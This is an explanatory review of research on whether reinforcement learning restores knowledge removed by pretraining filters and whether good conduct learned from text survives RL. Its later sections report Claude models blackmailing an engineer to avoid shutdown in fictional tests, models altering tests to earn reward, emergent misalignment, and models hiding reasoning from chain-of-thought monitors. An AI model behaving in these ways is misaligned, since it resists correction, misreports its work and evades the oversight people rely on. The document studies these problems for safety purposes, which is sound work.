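Experience can bring back filtered-out knowledge if later training exposes the model to the missing material, but it probably won't if that training is about something else. An agent could read the material while working, encounter it in a training task, learn it from another model, discover it by trial and error, or receive it in an update after release. Researchers have studied parts of each possibility, mostly with small models. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether ordinary RL restores what a filter removed.

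### Reading it while acting

An agent with a search tool can use facts it never learned in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that online retrieval limits what any measure taken during training can guarantee. But the agent loses access to the retrieved text once it leaves the context window. Whether the agent retains the knowledge after that depends on how its developers handle search results during RL.

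Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained language models to search Wikipedia while answering questions. The model writes a query between two markers, the system inserts three passages, and the model carries on writing. Each episode therefore mixes the model's text with Wikipedia's. Jin and colleagues *mask* the Wikipedia text, which means that they leave it out of the update:

training signal for a token = its advantage if the model wrote it, or 0 if the search returned it

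Suppose an agent is asked at what temperature gallium melts. It searches, reads a 400-token passage that gives 29.8°C, and writes a correct 20-token answer. The update makes the search query and the answer more likely, but it doesn't train the model to produce the passage. The agent mainly learns to search and to use what it finds.

Jin and colleagues masked the passages to stabilize training, not for safety. Across seven datasets, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly with masking and 34.3% without it. *R1-Searcher* (2025) and *MaskSearch* (2025) describe the same practice. Developers therefore have a reason to keep this accidental safeguard even if they never think about filtering.

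Masking leaves some gaps, because the update still reinforces what the model wrote itself, including the answer "29.8". *R-Search* (2025) masks the documents but deliberately trains on the agent's own restatement of the evidence in them. An agent that spent thousands of episodes on one subject could learn a good deal from its own notes.

A pretraining experiment gives a rough idea of how much a model can learn from text that it reads but never has to predict. Rathi and Radford let one model read medical tokens without training it to predict them (masking), and replaced those tokens with a placeholder in another model's corpus. Restoring normal prediction of medical text took about 3 times as many tokens after masking as after unlearning, compared with 13 times after replacement. Masking therefore made the knowledge harder to restore, but much less so than replacement did.

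Some methods, such as the world modelling in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Early Experience*, train on the observations, which stores that text in the model's parameters. Two agents could therefore start from the same filtered base model and read the same pages in training, yet retain very different amounts depending on the method.

The most direct safeguard is to run the corpus filter on search results before the agent sees them, or to limit the agent to approved documents. This works in training and after release, as long as the developer controls the search tool. Rathi and Radford also argue that filtering would remain useful even if a very capable model could learn a subject from a few search results, because the model would have to reason about it at length, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to spot the problem.

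### Meeting it in a training task

A training task can contain filtered-out material in its instructions, attached files, reference answer or rubric. The agent reads the instructions and files, but whether it remembers them after training depends on whether their tokens are masked from the loss. Usually only the grader sees the reference answer and rubric, and the agent just gets a score. With GRPO, that score can teach the agent a fact only if one of its attempts already contains that fact.

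In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured how RL affects factual recall. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer general-knowledge questions without search or written reasoning, rewarding correct answers, and then tested them on different facts. On one set of questions, a Llama model's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%.

The improvement depended on how often the models could already answer a question correctly. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before RL. Among the questions that the models first got wrong, RL corrected about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and only 6% to 13% of those with none. Before RL, the models could usually produce the same facts if given 256 attempts. RL brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions on which the models scored below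 6% before RL.

These results are reassuring only if the filter is thorough. If a few documents slip through, the model may retain their contents too weakly for an ordinary test to detect. RL on harmless trivia might then enable the model to recall those contents, because the models in this experiment also improved on facts that were not used in RL. Yang and colleagues did not study a filtered subject, so this is only a possibility.

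Some training methods do give the model the reference answer. The method in *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) adds it to the group of attempts, so that the model can learn even when all of its own attempts fail. Suppose four attempts earn a reward of 0 and the developer adds the reference answer as a fifth, with a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so under the usual GRPO formula the reference answer gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. The method is designed to teach new facts, and it would teach filtered ones just as well.

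Whether RL can bring back filtered knowledge also depends on the format of the task. A model that knows nothing about a subject still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so RL can teach it the answers by rewarding the correct guesses.

Developers can prevent most of this by screening tasks, reference answers and rubrics before training. That should be easier than filtering a corpus, at least while people still write most of the tasks.

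### Learning it from another model

A filtered model can also learn from a *teacher*, a model whose outputs it is trained to match. The teacher may write documents that the filtered model learns to predict. In *on-policy distillation*, the filtered model writes an attempt, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in it.

Training on a teacher model's probabilities can teach a fact much faster than training on a score. If the student writes that gallium melts at 40°C, a reward of 0 shows only that the answer was wrong. A teacher that can answer correctly puts most of its probability on "29.8" at that position. If the student trains on all of the teacher's probabilities, it can learn the right number from a single attempt, even though it would never have written that number itself.

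Whether distillation brings back filtered knowledge therefore depends mostly on the teacher's training data. Reflection AI used on-policy distillation to merge two teachers into Beam, one trained with large-scale RL and the other for safety. It trained the safety teacher from Beam's own pretrained checkpoint. Such a teacher has learned from the same filtered corpus as its student, so it can pass on removed knowledge only if it learned it later. An older model or one from another company may have been trained on data without the same filter. Beam can't show how much knowledge returns this way, because Reflection AI names no dangerous field among the subjects it filtered.

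Distillation can pass on the gaps in a model's knowledge as well as the knowledge itself. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 experiment in which Lee and colleagues made a model unlearn a subject, then trained a new model from scratch on its outputs. The new model performed about as well as one trained only on harmless data. A developer could therefore avoid teaching a new model the filtered-out knowledge by training it on the outputs of a model whose own training data was filtered.

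If the teacher was trained on more text than the student, the developer can remove prompts about the sensitive subject and screen all outputs from both models. It also helps to record each teacher's training corpus and the models that teacher learned from, since knowledge could pass through several generations of models before anyone noticed.

### Finding it by trial and error

If nobody supplies the missing knowledge, the agent has to discover it. To do so, it needs an environment that responds as the real world would, a reward that favours the right discovery, and some chance of trying the right thing. Filtering reduces that chance. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a November 2026 paper by Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, shows how much this can matter.

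The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In one type of game, a key opens a locked chest four times in five, but in a few instances the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is therefore the better choice. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a switch from key to hammer, then trained the models further with GRPO.

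When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in at most 1 of every 232, none of 90 runs learned it. RL made the rare switch rarer because it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the number of groups likely to contain a win with the new action:

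expected successful groups = number of groups × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

Here p is the chance that one attempt uses the new action and wins, and N is the number of attempts in a group. The chances are added up problem by problem because p varies. A run had a 50% chance of learning the switch with about 35 expected successful groups, and a 90% chance with about 80.

More training can therefore make up for rarity. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, which none of the earlier runs had learned at that level of rarity. This is a reason to worry about RL's growing share of compute, since a filter that works in a small experiment might fail in a much longer run.

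But the training budget only helps if the tasks reward the missing knowledge. DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained on about 333,000 groups of 16 attempts. Nobody has shown that the threshold of 35 applies to a model of that size. If it did, and every task rewarded one particular discovery, the run would have even odds of learning something the model got right once in 150,000 attempts. If only one task in a thousand rewarded it, the model would have to get it right about once in 145 attempts for the same odds. Rewards for spreadsheet work or passing software tests are very unlikely to favor knowledge of a hazardous field by accident.

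Even RL tasks about the missing subject may not bring the knowledge back. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments with zoo and school problems, half of the RL problems came from the new setting, but RL still failed when pretraining had barely covered that setting. RL also doesn't reliably recover what a model has lost. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes models that lost abilities during RL on a fixed set of problems and didn't regain them, because they no longer produced a correct attempt to reinforce.

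However, general skill can make filtered-out knowledge easier to rediscover. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the new tool on one type of obstacle, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from other obstacles to switch tools when the usual one fails. A frontier agent might likewise learn from harmless research how to plan experiments, diagnose failures and combine methods. If a discovery takes four steps and the agent has a 1 in 30 chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in 810,000 attempts. If general skill raises the chance at each step to 1 in 10, it succeeds about once in 10,000.

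The puzzle makes this transfer look easier than it would be in a laboratory, because the game offers only two tools for each obstacle. General skill can help an agent choose a good experiment, but the agent still needs a real laboratory or an accurate simulator to learn the result, and real experiments are slow. The makers of an accurate simulator build much of their knowledge into it, so connecting an agent to one partly undoes the filtering. Developers can decide which simulators and laboratory equipment an agent may use, and can closely examine any reward from a neighbouring field, where harmless and dangerous skills overlap.

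### Adding it after release

Training often continues after a model's release. A company may update its model with recent web pages or users' work, and anyone can train an open-weight model further. If Sutton's plan for agents that learn continually succeeds, each agent's parameters will change as it works, leaving no final version to test.

Filtering has an advantage over unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that a model that has unlearned something tends to recover it after fine-tuning on harmless data, whereas a model that never saw the material should not. O'Brien and colleagues' test with Wikipedia text is consistent with this.

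Training on the filtered subject can restore a lot of the lost knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the correlation between the filtered model's predictions and laboratory rankings was initially 0.116 lower than the unfiltered model's (1 is a perfect match). After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning that included the filtered kind of protein, the gap was 0.063. Another model, trained on the withheld data before the same fine-tuning, had no measurable gap. These results suggest that a company updating its own model needs to filter the new data as it filtered the original corpus. Users' work needs particular care, because a specialist's documents may contain what the filter removed from the web.

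A developer can't control further training of an open-weight model after releasing it, so any protection must already be in the parameters. Glarou and Jaggi's DETER tries to provide this protection by training against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They caution that how well such protection appears to hold depends on how hard the tester tries to undo it. Under stronger fine-tuning, several unlearning methods have proved substantially less durable than reported.

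A company may also want to restore some knowledge on purpose, for example for a medical laboratory. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add removable modules to a network and train it so that knowledge of each sensitive subject ends up mainly in its own module. With a module removed, models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters behaved much like models trained on filtered data. The approach might also suit learning from experience, if developers could direct what a model learns from episodes about a sensitive subject into a removable module. The method works during pretraining, so it would need new tests with RL.

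### Checking episodes and training runs

Developers can't catch everything by screening tasks, because an agent may come across a sensitive subject during a harmless one. They therefore need to filter episodes as well, and O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter should use little enough compute for this. But a classifier trained on web pages may miss sensitive material in an agent's abbreviated notes.

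Developers can filter episodes strictly because an agent can usually replace a discarded one by attempting a different task, whereas a rare web page may be impossible to replace. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if it removes anything remotely suspicious, though this also removes some useful text.

Tests of the model itself can catch what screening misses. Developers should run them during and after RL, both with and without search to tell whether the knowledge is in the parameters or comes from the tool. One attempt per question isn't enough, since Yang and colleagues found a lot of faint knowledge by making 128 attempts. A clean result for one training run also doesn't guarantee a clean result for the next. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' experiments, two runs with the same settings could end with one model using the new action everywhere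 and the other not using it at all.

OpenAI reported in October 2026, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it monitors every RL run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But a monitor that looks for misconduct could miss a well-behaved agent learning something its developers had tried to remove, so developers would also need to check for the filtered subjects.

### The experiment that is missing

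The nearest published case is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI gave its open-weight model gpt-oss further RL and the model's scores on several biology tests rose. OpenAI had filtered the model's corpus, reusing filters from GPT-4o, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). But the result doesn't show that RL restored filtered knowledge, because the training tasks came from biology, the model also stopped refusing questions, and there was no unfiltered version to compare it with. It is also unclear how much knowledge was missing, because gpt-oss had already done about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut back in the same way.

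A better experiment would start with twins, two models trained from scratch on the same corpus except that one corpus had been through the filter. Both would then get identical RL. The subject should be a harmless substitute, such as the medical knowledge that Rathi and Radford used. What matters is how much of the gap between the twins disappears:

share recovered = 1 − (gap after RL ÷ gap before RL)

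For example, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 36.3% on the harder version of their test and the filtered one scored 25.7%, a gap of 10.6 points. Suppose RL raised these scores to 40% and 32%. The gap would shrink to 8 points, so the filtered model would have made up about a quarter of the original gap. Without the unfiltered model for comparison, a researcher might attribute the filtered model's whole 6.3-point rise to returning knowledge, when more than half of it would have come from RL making both models better at the test.

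Researchers should train the twins with several kinds of RL: mathematics and code without search; research tasks with search results masked, so that the model doesn't train on them; the same research tasks without masking; and tasks from a neighbouring subject. If the gap closed only when the model trained on search results, masking would be an important safeguard. If it closed after mathematics and code alone, filtering would be much weaker than the existing evidence suggests. They should also measure how much fine-tuning each filtered model then needs to catch up, since RL might make the subject easier to relearn without raising the score.

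Existing models are a poor substitute for twins because it can be hard to tell what their pretraining covered. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tests existing models and also runs a controlled experiment that adds new knowledge. For the existing models, its authors had to estimate whether pretraining had covered a fact from how often the relevant terms appeared together. They acknowledge that this is not a definitive measure.

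O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, so other researchers could run a first version of this experiment now. Those models are small and weren't meant to compete with the best of their size, so RL might do little for either one. If the gap between them remained after RL, that would be weak evidence about a frontier model, which starts with far more general skill and goes through far more RL.

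## Does good conduct learned from text survive reinforcement learning?

Developers also use the training corpus to influence how a model behaves. A model needs no special knowledge to lie or to cheat on a test, so removing text isn't enough, and researchers have tried adding documents that show good conduct and explain the reasons for it. In their experiments, the effects outlasted further supervised training, and in one experiment at Anthropic they also outlasted RL that rewarded harmless behaviour. The evidence is much less encouraging for the harder case, RL in which bad conduct earns more reward than good conduct.

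### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on altered web text. They scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A language model then rewrote those that scored between 1 and 3, putting the harmful content in context. For example, a bare web page about a racist atrocity became a conversation in which a parent explains it to a child.

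The researchers rewrote the worst documents, those with scores of 4 or 5, as dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into articles on moral education. They inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages so that the model would learn to distinguish them from other text. When the finished model writes, a program can discard the continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

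After pretraining and ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics and tested them again.

| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
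| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | 8.4% |

The model trained only on the safest documents did worst, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Timing also mattered, as about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers introduced the warning tags only in the later safety training.

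The mathematics training was a mild test because the models only imitated written solutions. Maini and colleagues did not use RL, which might have led the models to find ways to cheat.

### What models learn from stories about AI

A typical corpus contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model learns from such text how an AI assistant is supposed to behave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

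The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. From that baseline, removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate to 31%, adding bad examples raised it to 51%, and adding good examples lowered it to 9%.

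The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in the questions, so the researchers also tested the model on 1,503 questions with no matching documents. Good examples reduced bad choices on these from 40% to 6%, while bad examples made no difference. The model had evidently learned more than the answers to particular questions.

All four models then received the same supervised training on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct bad behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it clearly.

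Developers may not have to retrain a model from scratch to get these benefits. Adding the good examples only in a final round of a billion tokens produced a rate of 15.2% after all later training, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout. Data filtering offers no comparable way to avoid retraining. However, the good examples reduced average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

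The scenarios measure which action a model picks from a list, and these models were too weak for realistic tests of agent behavior over long tasks. Tice and colleagues also left out RL with verifiable rewards. In a separate test, their good examples failed to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly in other situations. Reward hacking during RL can be the bad conduct that triggers it.

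### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to correct a fault in Claude. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think safety training left a gap because nearly all of it was ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar and dramatic situation, the model relied instead on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude.

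Training the model on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced bad conduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the AI's decision reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text by training instead on examples in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The model trained this way also did better on a broader test of conduct, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass the blackmail test.

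Documents written in the style of pretraining text also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and others were stories, none about blackmail, in which AIs acted well.

Good results on familiar tests can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. After these improvements, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team still wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

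Text can also affect what a model learns from later training. After pretraining but before the usual alignment training, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models were meant to behave. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values depending on which of these documents they had been trained on. Such documents might therefore have lasting benefits even if later training changes the model a great deal, because they influence the direction of the change.

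Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefits survived RL. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and then applied RL in environments designed to make the models harmless. The benefits lasted throughout, and the documents and RL together produced a better model than RL alone.

This is the most direct evidence that conduct learned from text can survive RL. But the reward favoured the same conduct as the documents, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the two conflicted. Kutasov and colleagues write that they neither claim nor believe that their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

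### When misconduct earns more reward

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task, earning a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In four attempts, it alters the tests so that they always pass. It works honestly in the other 12 and succeeds in four of them. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so under GRPO each dishonest attempt gets an advantage of +1, while the honest attempts average about −0.33. The update makes tampering more common, whatever the model learned from its corpus.

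If all the honest attempts had succeeded too, every advantage would have been zero and training would not have reinforced tampering. If they had all failed, the advantage of tampering would have risen to about +1.7. Cheating therefore spreads fastest on tasks the model can rarely solve honestly. Developers look for tasks near the limit of a model's ability, so they also give it the strongest incentive to cheat whenever the scoring has a flaw.

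Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure such pressures, intended to explain why some traits become more common during RL. If developers could identify which rewards favour a bad trait, they could fix those rewards instead of trying to train the trait away afterwards.

The damage can also spread beyond the tasks where the model cheats. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to hack rewards in its production environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes that experiment and their attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute. One plausible explanation is that, in human writing, people who cheat often do other bad things, so a model that learns to cheat may also pick up those other behaviors.

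That explanation suggests an odd remedy, *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer tells the model that the hack is allowed, for example by stating that the only goal is to make the tests pass by any means. The model may still learn to alter tests, but because it has permission, the training doesn't also teach it to disobey. Tice and colleagues list this among the best available defences against emergent misalignment.

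The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. In the LessWrong discussion of Golechha and colleagues' work, a commenter pointed out that an instruction to hack produced the most misconduct on average, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. Most of the misconduct was in a single test, about framing a colleague, and the measurements were uncertain. Inoculation prompting may work, but developers can't yet rely on it for every model and environment. A reliable reward would be safer because the model would gain nothing by cheating.

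Anthropic's recent experience shows how hard these problems are to catch. When it assessed recent cybersecurity incidents, the company could not identify a single root cause, and it had had no warning of misconduct this severe from its pre-release tests. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. But it also found that biased reasoning was less common in its newer models, and it suspects this is partly due to better RL environments. RL can therefore improve conduct or damage it, depending on what the environments reward.

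### How much RL can good habits withstand?

*RL's Razor* (2025) argues that RL changes a model less than supervised training does. Supervised training can push the model towards text it would almost never have written, whereas RL only makes the model's own attempts more or less likely. If a habit has no effect on reward, RL is unlikely to change it much. By this reasoning, the good conduct that survived supervised mathematics training in *Safety Pretraining* might also survive RL on mathematics, provided that cheating didn't increase reward.

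The same may not hold for a very long run, because each update starts from the model that the last one produced, so many small changes can add up. The direction of change also matters more for safety than the amount, since a model could learn to alter tests while remaining almost the same in every other respect.

However, RL can't reinforce what the model never tries, so a rare habit is somewhat less likely to be reinforced. Filtered knowledge is hard to rediscover for the same reason. If one task in 100 had a flaw that let cheating always succeed, a run the size of R1-Zero's, with 333,000 groups of 16 attempts, would include 3,330 groups where the model could learn to cheat.

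| How often the model cheats at the start | Groups expected to include successful cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 attempt in 100 | 495 |
| 1 attempt in 500 | 105 |
| 1 attempt in 10,000 | 5 |

In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' experiments, a model had a 50% chance of learning a rare action after about 35 groups that included a success with it. If that figure applied here, a model that cheated once in 10,000 attempts would probably stay honest, while the other two would probably learn to cheat. The middle row shows a fivefold reduction, the same as Tice and colleagues achieved on their main set of questions. That reduction would slow the spread of cheating in this example but probably not prevent it.

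A run ten times as long would raise the lowest figure from 5 to 53, making even the most honest model more likely than not to learn to cheat. Repairing nine out of ten flawed tasks would bring the figure back to 5. Good conduct learned from text can therefore delay cheating, but it can't replace careful work on the rewards, and the longer the run, the smaller the share of tasks that can be flawed without making cheating likely.

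The figures for a frontier model could be very different. The example also assumes the model is equally likely to cheat on every task. A more capable model may notice flaws that a weaker one would miss, so its rate of cheating could rise during the run even before RL rewards the first success.

### Can people still read the reasoning?

Reasoning models first learn from human text how to set out an argument in words, and developers read this written reasoning to look for misconduct. Human text might therefore help keep models understandable. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make future systems harder to interpret. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which was an early hint of this problem.

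RL is only part of the problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is solving problems without writing out the reasoning, which leaves the monitor with nothing to read. The other is controlling what appears in the reasoning, which could let a model leave out the incriminating part.

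Better pretraining and some changes in network design improved the first ability. RL and training on text from other models could improve the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) makes the same point about pretraining. It collects evidence that models built on base models that predict text better can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning.

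Learning from human text therefore gives a model a readable way to reason, but as the model gets better at predicting text, it needs to write down less of its reasoning. Replacing RL with more pretraining would not by itself keep models easy to monitor.

How developers use RL also makes a large difference. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon that describes a small training run in which the reward depended partly on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the reasoning alone would have missed these hacks.

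The model had also begun to hack more often. In a similar run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google used neither run for a production model, and the results come from one small experiment. They suggest that developers can keep reasoning more informative by not scoring it, even if they use just as much RL. But developers then can't use the reward to discourage bad reasoning directly.

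### Silver and Sutton's case for correcting the reward

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. If agents pursue long-term goals on their own, people will have fewer opportunities to step in. But Silver and Sutton also expect some safety benefits. Unlike a system that stays fixed after training, an agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it, or adapt when a piece of hardware failed.

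They also argue that people could correct a bad reward gradually. Their example is an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up all of the Earth's resources. In their version, the reward would change in response to signs of human concern long before that happened. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another when someone games the system, and they admit that gradual correction can't guarantee perfect alignment.

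Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Silver and Sutton's proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved. Gradual correction works when people can see mistakes and undo them, as when a health assistant recommends too many late walks. It is much less reliable when an agent can earn approval by hiding damage or can prevent people from changing its reward. The proposal's two-level scheme leaves both incentives in place, because the agent still learns to maximise whatever reward it has at the time. An agent capable of serious harm would also be better at hiding damage and blocking changes to its reward, so success in correcting weak agents would not show that the method works on strong ones.

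The other benefit Silver and Sutton expect comes from the time that real-world experience takes. A new drug needs trials however quickly an AI designs it, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement. The delays are substantial in medicine but much shorter in software, where an agent can get results within minutes or hours. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, so the delays have the least effect on AI self-improvement.

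### Would limits on pretraining increase the risk?

If RL is more likely than pretraining to damage a model's conduct, a policy that restricts only pretraining could increase that damage. Kaplan raised this concern in December 2026 in response to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, he argued that companies would put more effort into RL, which may be more likely to make AI depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

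Kaplan says only that RL may pose the greater risk, and he presents flawed environments as one contributing factor in the incidents. His warning is plausible because each additional environment could have a flawed reward that teaches a model to cheat. But the effect of a limit would depend on how developers used the additional RL. A company that used it to train harmless conduct in well-designed environments might improve its models, as Kutasov and colleagues did. Unrestricted pretraining also has risks because it makes models better at working without readable reasoning.

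Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on pretraining loss would be worth having. They consider it incomplete, because it doesn't cover advances outside pretraining, but not harmful, and they think developers could add further limits later. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Unlike pretraining loss, these three measures could reveal changes during RL.
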